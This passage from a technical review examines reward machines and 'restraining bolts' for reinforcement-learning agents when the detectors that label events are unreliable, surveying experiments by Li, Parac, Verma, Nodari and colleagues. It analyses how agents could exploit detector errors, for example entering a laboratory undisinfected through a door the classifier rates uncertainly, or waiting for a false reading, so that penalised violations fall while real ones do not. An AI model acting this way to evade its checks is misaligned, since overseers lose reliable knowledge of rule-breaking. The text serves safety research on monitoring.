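A false report of *dis* has the opposite meaning but a similar effect, because it moves the automaton to "disinfected", where entry is not penalised. If each detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of steps, independently of the other, the automaton leaves its starting state by mistake in 87 per cent of 100-step episodes in the corridor. It moves to "rule broken" in about half of those episodes and to "disinfected" in the rest. Without resets, and with a penalty only on arrival in "rule broken", a later real entry goes unpenalised in all of them.

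Waiting for such a mistake can be the best policy. Suppose only the *dis* detector errs, on 1 per cent of steps, and the trip to the real station and back takes 200 steps. With γ = 0.999, the trip is worth 8.2 points, while standing at the door until the code changes by mistake is worth 9.1.

A single report from a sensor that is 99 per cent accurate can also be less reliable than that figure suggests. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, calculate this for a coffee-machine sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time both when a machine is present and when none is. Because only 2 of the 108 cells on the map contain a machine, a positive reading is correct only 65 per cent of the time.

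The share of violation alarms that are correct falls as the agent improves. If a real violation occurs on one step in 1,000, only 9 per cent of an equally accurate detector's alarms are correct. An agent that rarely breaks the rule will therefore receive most of its penalties for violations it did not commit.

### Tracking the automaton with uncertain labels

A designer who knows that the detectors are unreliable can replace the single code with an estimated probability for each memory state. Li and colleagues analyse this as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent's observations may reveal only part of the state. Their framework uses reward machines and keeps the true rewards during training, so it covers errors in the code but not in the penalties.

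The problem is equivalent to a partially observable MDP whose hidden states pair the world's state with the automaton's memory state (Theorem 4.1). The detector does not appear in this formulation, so replacing it with another does not change the best achievable behaviour (Theorem 4.2). An ideal agent could do the detector's calculation itself, because the detector uses only the agent's own past observations and actions. A good detector can still make the best behaviour much easier to learn.

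A restraining bolt does not fit this description directly, because its detectors are separate sensors and may register things that the agent cannot, such as a guest's age. To apply the theorems, the designer would have to treat the sensor readings passed to the agent as part of its observations. A better sensor would then change the observations and therefore the best achievable behaviour.

Theorem 4.3 shows that an agent that observes the full state of the world does no worse if it never receives the true labels, because it can work them out from its own history. The laboratory robot's position determines both *lab* and *dis*, so a robot that remembered its route would know whether it had disinfected. A robot that uses a table indexed only by position and the reported code does not remember its route, so a wrong code can still mislead it.

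If part of the state is hidden, true labels can help the agent earn more reward. In the proof's example, the world is always in the same one of two states, which look identical, and a different action earns 1 point in each. Without labels, the agent can only guess, which earns half a point per step on average. A true label reveals the state, so the agent can choose correctly from then on.

Li and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the memory state:

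- **Best guess**, which they call Naive, takes the most plausible label at each step and moves the automaton accordingly. A mistake carries over into every later estimate.
- **Independent belief updating** keeps a probability for each memory state. At each step, the new probability of a state is the sum, over every old state and label that lead to it, of the old state's probability times the label's probability.
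- **Temporal dependency modelling** predicts the probabilities of the memory states directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step.

Keeping probabilities seems safer than guessing, but independent updating has a serious flaw, which their gold-mining example illustrates. A robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It assigns each cell a probability of containing gold. If it digs in a cell with a probability of 0.3, independent updating correctly gives a 0.3 probability that it now has gold. If it digs there k times, the estimate rises to

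1 − 0.7ᵏ

which is 0.51 after two attempts and 0.97 after ten. In reality it stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or does not, and digging again adds no information. The method treats ten copies of one uncertain judgement as ten separate chances.

In this example, the third method updates the estimate only the first time the robot digs in a cell. The best-guess method makes a different mistake by counting any probability of at least 0.5 as gold. One of the pyrite cells has a 0.6 probability of being gold, so after digging there, the robot is certain that it has gold. An earlier version of the work, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), warns that the estimated memory state "may rapidly diverge from reality".

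The coffee-machine sensor has the same problem. Parac and colleagues show that if the robot stays in one cell and the sensor keeps repeating the same positive reading, independent updating raises the probability that the robot has found coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Their own method uses independent updating and calculates the agent's reward from the resulting probabilities, so the error also affects the reward.

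With a laboratory bolt built this way, the robot could learn to enter without disinfecting. Suppose a reflection beside the door sets off the *dis* detector, and the bolt multiplies its penalty of 20 points by the probability that the robot is undisinfected. After one reading, that probability is 0.35 and the penalty for entering is 7 points, which is enough to deter the robot. After a second reading from the same reflection, the probability is 0.12 and the penalty is only 2.4 points. The robot then gets more reward by waiting one step and entering than by disinfecting.

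### Which method can be exact

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if some ideal detector exists with which it gives the correct probability of every memory state after every possible history. Their results are as follows:

| Method | What the detector supplies at each step | Can be exact if the agent observes the full state | Can be exact if part of the state is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
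| Best guess | One label | Yes | Not always |
| Independent belief updating | A probability for each possible label | Yes | Not always |
| Temporal dependency modelling | A probability for each memory state | Yes | Yes |

The failures in the last column come from the methods themselves, so a better detector cannot fix them. For example, suppose an undisinfected robot goes through an unmarked door that is equally likely to lead to the laboratory or to a storeroom. The correct probability of "rule broken" is 0.5, which independent updating can give but the best-guess method cannot, because it must choose 0 or 1. On the next step the robot recognises the storeroom shelves, and the correct probability drops to 0. A method that uses the whole history can return to 0, but independent updating cannot, because no label leads out of "rule broken" and the probability it assigns to that state can therefore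 never fall.

However, a "yes" entry for consistency means only that the method would be right with a perfect detector. For temporal dependency modelling, the proof assumes a detector that already outputs the correct probabilities. A real detector has to learn them from examples that show the true memory state. It learns them for one particular automaton, so a new rule requires new training. Li and colleagues also point out that some transitions may be too rare to provide enough examples. With a safety rule, the transition into "rule broken" is likely to be one of them.

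### Detection during exploration

A detector is most reliable in situations like those in its training data, but an exploring agent often encounters different ones. Suppose a laboratory trains its detector on 10,000 readings from ordinary operation, of which ten show an undisinfected entry. A detector that missed all ten could still be 99.9 per cent accurate. It would then miss violations while the agent was learning, when the agent enters through unusual doors and at unusual angles and commits many of them. The (1 − m) in the expected penalty refers to the situations the agent meets while exploring, not to the average reading.

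Training on random behaviour has the opposite problem. Li and colleagues trained the detectors for their three larger tasks on 2,000 episodes each, with an agent acting at random. Such data cover clumsy exploration well but may include few examples of what a skilled policy does later, such as reaching the last stages of a long task.

These experiments did not measure whether learning makes detection harder, so that claim rests on argument so far. In two of the three tasks, Li and colleagues kept training the detectors on data from the learning agent, deliberately removing the mismatch to study the effect of hidden information alone. Measuring the effect of learning would require freezing a detector and comparing its miss rate on early exploration, late training and the finished policy.

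The effect need not be harmful. In the third task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour, and the detectors were least certain near the distance at which a touch began to count. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained agents compensated by driving closer, where the reading was clear. Those agents received the true reward, so they benefited from reliable detection. When the bolt's own readings determine the reward, an agent can instead gain by going where detection fails.

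## Experiments with unreliable detectors

Experiments with faulty detectors differ in whether detection errors can corrupt the agent's reward, its memory-state code or both. In the most direct test of a restraining bolt, errors could corrupt both. In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the original scheme's exact detectors with image classifiers, and the bolt calculated the agent's rewards from the same classifiers.

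### A bolt that reads images

Each proposition has its own classifier, which takes an image and returns the probability that the proposition is true. If the probability is below 0.5, the bolt treats the proposition as false. Between 0.5 and 0.9 it treats the proposition as true with low confidence, and above 0.9 as true with high confidence. The automaton makes the same move at either confidence level, but the bolt subtracts a fixed penalty for every low-confidence proposition involved in the move.

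The penalty is usually smaller than the reward for satisfying the rule. For example, if the reward for visiting a corner is 20 points and the penalty is 5, a visit that the classifier rates at 0.95 earns 20 points, one rated at 0.87 earns 15 after the penalty, and one rated at 0.45 earns nothing.

Verma and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid. The agent earned 100 points for reaching a green square and lost 1.5 points per step. They tried four rules:

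- stay on the edge of the grid
- avoid the top-right corner
- visit the top-right corner only once
- visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner, but not both, and only once

The researchers trained agents with PPO, DQN and A2C (an older relative of PPO), but didn't try every algorithm with every rule. Training took between 4,000 and 165,000 frames. They judged that the agent followed the rule in all eight combinations they tried.

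They judged this by eye. A person can easily follow a route on such a small grid, but watching a few routes does not give a violation rate. It is also unclear whether they checked the routes against the third rule as worded or against its printed formula, which is weaker. The formula requires only a visit to the corner with no later visit, so an agent that goes there twice still satisfies it on the second visit.

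The published figures also conflict. The agents reportedly took 59 to 104 steps on average to reach the square, which would have lost them 88 to 156 points, yet their average rewards were 64 to 81 points. The bolt's rewards can't explain the difference, because the highest possible totals listed with the rule included are only 82 to 94 points.

The fifth test used Breakout, where the rule required the agent to clear the left column of bricks at some point. After 2.8 million frames, the DQN agent had not learned to do this, and its average reward was −240. De Giacomo and colleagues had trained agents on a harder version of this rule, but with exact detectors. Verma and colleagues report no Breakout run with exact detectors or with another algorithm, so the failure may have come from the classifiers, the penalties or DQN itself. They also don't explain why the average reward was negative when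 the game, as they describe it, only adds points.

### Rewarding compliance that the bolt can detect

The fourth rule on the grid offered the same reward whether the agent satisfied it at the bottom-left or the top-right corner. The classifier for the top-right corner worked perfectly, but the one for the bottom-left corner never returned a probability above 0.87, so any visit it detected there incurred the penalty. The agent went to the top-right corner.

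The charge gives the agent a reason to make this choice, but the evidence that it caused the choice is weak. Verma and colleagues report results for only one algorithm under this rule and no repeated runs, and an agent with no preference would pick the top-right corner about half the time. Training again with the charge set to zero would have been a simple way to check.

They intended the agent to comply in a way that the bolt could detect. This makes sense for a duty. If a laboratory has two disinfection stations and a camera covers only one clearly, the robot should learn to use that one, so that its supervisor can be more confident that it has disinfected. As a result, the robot may sometimes walk farther than the rule requires.

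For a prohibition, the scheme can have the opposite effect. Suppose the bolt subtracts 20 points for an undisinfected entry, and the detector rates such entries at 0.95 through the main door and 0.45 through a side door. The robot loses 20 points only at the main door, because the bolt treats any rating below 0.5 as false and adds no penalty for uncertainty. The robot therefore does best by breaking the rule where the detector's rating is uncertain.

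A designer could reduce this problem by penalizing every reading between 0.1 and 0.9. When both doors are equally close and γ = 0.9, the robot gains 4.7 points by not disinfecting, so a penalty of 5 would deter it from using the side door. The penalty would not help if the detector wrongly rated those entries at 0.05, because that reading is outside the penalized range.

The grid experiment does not show whether agents exploit such gaps, because under the second rule the agent had to avoid the top-right corner, where the classifier made no mistakes.

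### Training with correct labels and testing with faulty ones

An agent trained with the original restraining bolt faces unreliable detectors only after training, when its policy leaves the simulator. Nodari and Cerutti (2023) studied this situation using reward machines in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents on each of two tasks with correct labels, then tested each agent on 1,000 episodes with corrupted labels. At each step, with a probability they called the noise level, they removed one proposition from the label or replaced it with a random one.

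In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find the cookie. In SymbolWorld, the agent starts with an instruction that shows a symbol and sometimes an arrow, and has to go to that symbol in the room indicated.

| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
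| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Most single labelling errors did not cause the agents to fail. At a noise level of 1 per cent, a CookieWorld episode of 36 steps has up to a 30 per cent chance of containing a wrong label, but the agents failed in only 1.7 per cent of episodes.

The failures in SymbolWorld were more worrying than those in CookieWorld, even though SymbolWorld looks safer in the table. Agents in CookieWorld failed only by running out of time, while agents in SymbolWorld failed only by going to the wrong symbol. If an error changes the instruction when the agent first reads it, the automaton moves to the state for a different task, and the agent then carries out that task competently, even if all later labels are correct. A false report of *dis* would send the laboratory robot straight in for the same reason.

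Success rates in SymbolWorld are high partly because random noise rarely causes a detector error when it would do the most harm. Someone tampering with a sensor could deliberately cause errors at those moments.

### Reversing through a red light

An agent that trains with unreliable labels can learn to allow for them. Li and colleagues tested how well this works with their three ways of estimating the memory state: best guess, independent belief updating and temporal dependency modelling. All agents received the true rewards during training. For comparison, they also trained an agent with correct labels and one with a memory but no automaton, and they ran each method eight times.

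The 2,000 random episodes behind each task's detectors contained about 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching.

In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and then returns home, earning 1 point for each stage. If it runs a red light, it receives a penalty, but only when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light's colour when it reverses through the junction.

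Agents that used the best guess often reversed through the junction, including when the light was red. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so the best guess was that no violation had occurred. Agents that used either of the other methods kept track of the possibility of a violation. They faced the junction and waited for green.

The true penalty should have taught the best-guess agents not to reverse. A likely reason it failed is that the penalty arrived long after the violation, and the memory-state code was the same whether or not the light had been red. The penalty would then have appeared to occur at random when the agents arrived home. A correct reward can therefore lose much of its effect if the code does not record the event that the reward depends on.

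### Waiting outside the kitchen

In Kitchen, the agent starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure the dishes are clean, the stove is wiped and the rubbish is out before it leaves. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the agent can't find out which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. It earns 1 point for leaving the house with all three done, and loses 0.05 points for opening the kitchen door and for each chore it carries out.

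Agents that used independent belief updating wandered around outside the kitchen and never did the chores. Their method made the same mistake as in the gold-mining example and counted the 1/3 probability afresh at every step, so after t steps the estimate for each chore was

1 − (2/3)ᵗ

After ten steps, this probability is 98 per cent for one chore and 95 per cent for all three together. The true probability that all three were done from the start is 1/27, about 4 per cent, however long the agent waits.

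Waiting did not make the kitchen cleaner or earn the agent extra reward, since the rewards depended on the true state of the chores. But once the estimate was close to certain, nothing in the agent's memory state indicated that work remained.

The best-guess method worked well here, although its initial estimate could also be wrong. It assumed that no chore was done, because 1/3 is below 0.5. The agent therefore had to enter the kitchen, where it could find out the truth. Li and colleagues list the typical behaviour under each method, including for the smaller gold-mining task:

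| Method | Gold Mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Digs up worthless pyrite and takes it to the depot | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Enters and does the chores |
| Independent belief updating | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Waits for green | Wanders outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Digs in several different places | Waits for green | Enters and does the chores |

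All three methods produced effective policies in Colour Matching, the task with the robot car and the pillars, even though only temporal dependency modelling tracked the memory state accurately on recorded random behaviour. Tracking accuracy on random behaviour therefore doesn't by itself predict how well a trained agent will do.

The agent using temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as the agent given correct labels in every task, while the agent without an automaton made little progress in any. These comparisons use the true reward, so an agent could not improve its score by exploiting its detector's errors. However, the red-light penalty is only part of that score, and Li and colleagues do not report how many red lights the agents ran.

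### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

In the experiments so far, the designer supplied the automaton. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), the agent also learns the automaton. After each episode, the agent knows for certain whether it succeeded, failed for good or did neither. A logic-programming system then looks for a small automaton that explains most of the recorded episodes. It can leave some records unexplained if explaining them would make the automaton too complicated, which keeps it from fitting every sensor error. If the automaton's estimates disagree too much with the actual outcomes, the system learns a new one.

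The agents worked in an office laid out as a 12-by-9 grid. In the three tasks, they had to take coffee to an office, collect coffee and mail before going to the office, or visit four places in order. They also had to avoid decorations. The researchers set the detectors to be correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5.

When only the sensors for the first step of the task were noisy, the agents often did about as well as agents with a handcrafted automaton, but they did worse at the highest noise level in the coffee-and-mail task and at the two highest levels in the four-place task. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy and detections were correct half the time, the experiment did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues put the practical minimum for the share of correct detections at about 0.75.

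Another experiment used a fixed threshold instead of probabilities. When detections were correct 80 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.7 accepted them all and worked well, while a threshold of 0.9 rejected them all and made learning impossible. The bolt with image classifiers uses both kinds of cut-off, but it is less brittle because its upper threshold changes only the charge.

In their extended study, published in 2026, Parac and colleagues replaced the table of estimates with a neural network and added a task with moving balls in a continuous space. They tested the method with detections that were correct 100, 90 and 80 per cent of the time. With noise limited to the first step, the method solved all the tasks except the four-place task at 80 per cent, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did well in most tasks without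 noise but much worse with it.

Longer tasks were harder. When 80 per cent of detections were correct, the agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle with four and did very badly with five. If each recorded visit is genuine with probability 0.8, a record of three visits is entirely genuine 51 per cent of the time, but a record of five only 33 per cent. The system therefore has fewer error-free examples of longer sequences to learn from.

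### When the correct automaton does worse

Surprisingly, when all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy in the extended study, agents that learned their automaton did better than agents with a perfect handcrafted one. With the handcrafted automaton, false readings for the coffee machine and the office could together move the estimate of task progress from start to end. The small probability of this happening built up at every step, and the episode could end before the agent had done anything. The probability built up more slowly with the learned automaton.

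When detectors are faulty, the automaton that states a task correctly is therefore not always the best one to run. Choosing one that suits the detectors can help when only completing the task matters, as in delivering coffee, but this approach is less suitable for safety rules because the chosen automaton may no longer express the rule the designer wrote.

In a further test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed events and false alarms. The average score was 0.94 for the coffee machine, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, with a minimum of 0.40. The lowest-scoring classifier was therefore the one for decorations, the only thing the agents had to avoid. Even agents with the perfect automaton did not reach the best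 possible performance. The researchers give learning curves but do not report how often the agents ran into decorations.

Detector errors could also distort the agents' rewards. In the extended study, the reward at each step is the rise in the estimated probability of success minus the rise in the estimated probability of failure. An agent could therefore collect reward by staying where a sensor gives false readings, as in the coffee-machine example, but Parac and colleagues report that inflated estimates made little practical difference in their experiments. Inflated estimates may matter more with real sensors, which can repeat the same false reading, than with simulated ones that err at random.

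### Vision-language models as detectors

Most of these detectors needed labelled data for each new task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, might avoid much of that labelling. Li and colleagues tested this in Traffic Light using GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They gave it pictures of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the red triangle that marks the agent. They used its answers to estimate the memory state with the best-guess and independent-updating methods.

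On 100 recorded episodes of random behaviour, GPT-4o's estimates were nearly as accurate as those from a detector trained on correct labels, even though GPT-4o had received no training for the task. The researchers did not train an agent using its answers. Better colour recognition would probably not have stopped the best-guess agents from reversing through red lights, because they did so when the light was out of view.

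In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026), a language model writes the automaton from a plain-English task description, and a vision-language model labels which propositions are true in each image. The agent's rewards are calculated from these labels. Querying the vision-language model at every training step would be impractical, so for agents that learn by acting, *RM-VLM* trains a smaller classifier on its labels. The classifier can then reproduce any systematic mistakes in those labels.

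The automaton stores the memory, so the vision-language model has to evaluate only one image at a time. Parac, Ardon and colleagues chose this division because such models can be biased when they score a whole sequence. They may rate an image more highly because it comes later, even if the agent has made no progress.

The method also uses knowledge of the environment to filter out detector errors. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report that it is open cannot complete the task until the automaton has registered the unlocking. If every object has both a colour and a shape, a report of a shape without a colour is suspect. These filters can also hide real events. If the detector misses the unlocking, the automaton may ignore a drawer that really has opened, and with a safety rule, the ignored event could be the violation.

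To update its estimates, the method requires two rates for each proposition: how often the vision-language model detects it correctly and how often the model raises a false alarm. Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate these rates by comparing the model's labels with correct ones on some of the recorded episodes, so the method still needs some correct labels. Because each rate is an average, it would not show that a detector works at nine laboratory doors but fails at the tenth.

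RM-VLM achieved higher success rates than other reward methods based on vision-language models in all three domains tested: a grid world, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D environment. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also describe two alternatives. ARM-FM uses AI models to build the automaton but implements the labelling function from the environment's source code, which avoids perception errors but requires access to that code. Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns its detectors from recorded episodes labelled by hand.

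### What the experiments measured

The designs differ in whether a detection error can change the training reward, and in what the researchers measured afterwards:

| Experiments | Basis of the training reward | Can detection errors change it? | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | The bolt's image classifiers | Yes | Average reward; compliance judged by eye |
| Nodari and Cerutti | Correct labels | No | Task success with corrupted labels |
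| Li and colleagues | Correct labels | No | True reward; accuracy of the estimated memory state |
| Parać and colleagues, 2024, and Parac and colleagues, 2026 | Estimates from noisy labels | Yes | Total reward per episode |
| Parac, Ardon and colleagues | Labels from a vision-language model | Yes | Task success |

Only the first of these experiments directly assessed whether agents kept a rule, and it did so by eye. Total reward is a poor substitute because an agent can lose reward by being slow as well as by breaking a rule. For the two studies in which the automaton was learned, it is also unclear whether the reported totals come from the environment or from the agent's own estimates. If they come from the estimates, a false reading could raise the total.

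If a bolt calculates penalties from its own faulty readings, its errors can change the reward. The red-light agents are therefore only indirect evidence about such a bolt, because they broke the rule even though the penalty was correct. A bolt that used their detector's best guess would not have penalized them at all for reversing through on red.

Researchers could easily measure the effect of an unreliable detector in simulation. A simulator has the correct value of every proposition, so a second automaton could read those values and count real violations without affecting the agent. If reported violations fell during training while real ones did not, the agent would be learning to avoid detection. The 6-by-6 grid would be large enough for this test, provided that the unreliable classifier is the one for the corner the agent has to avoid.
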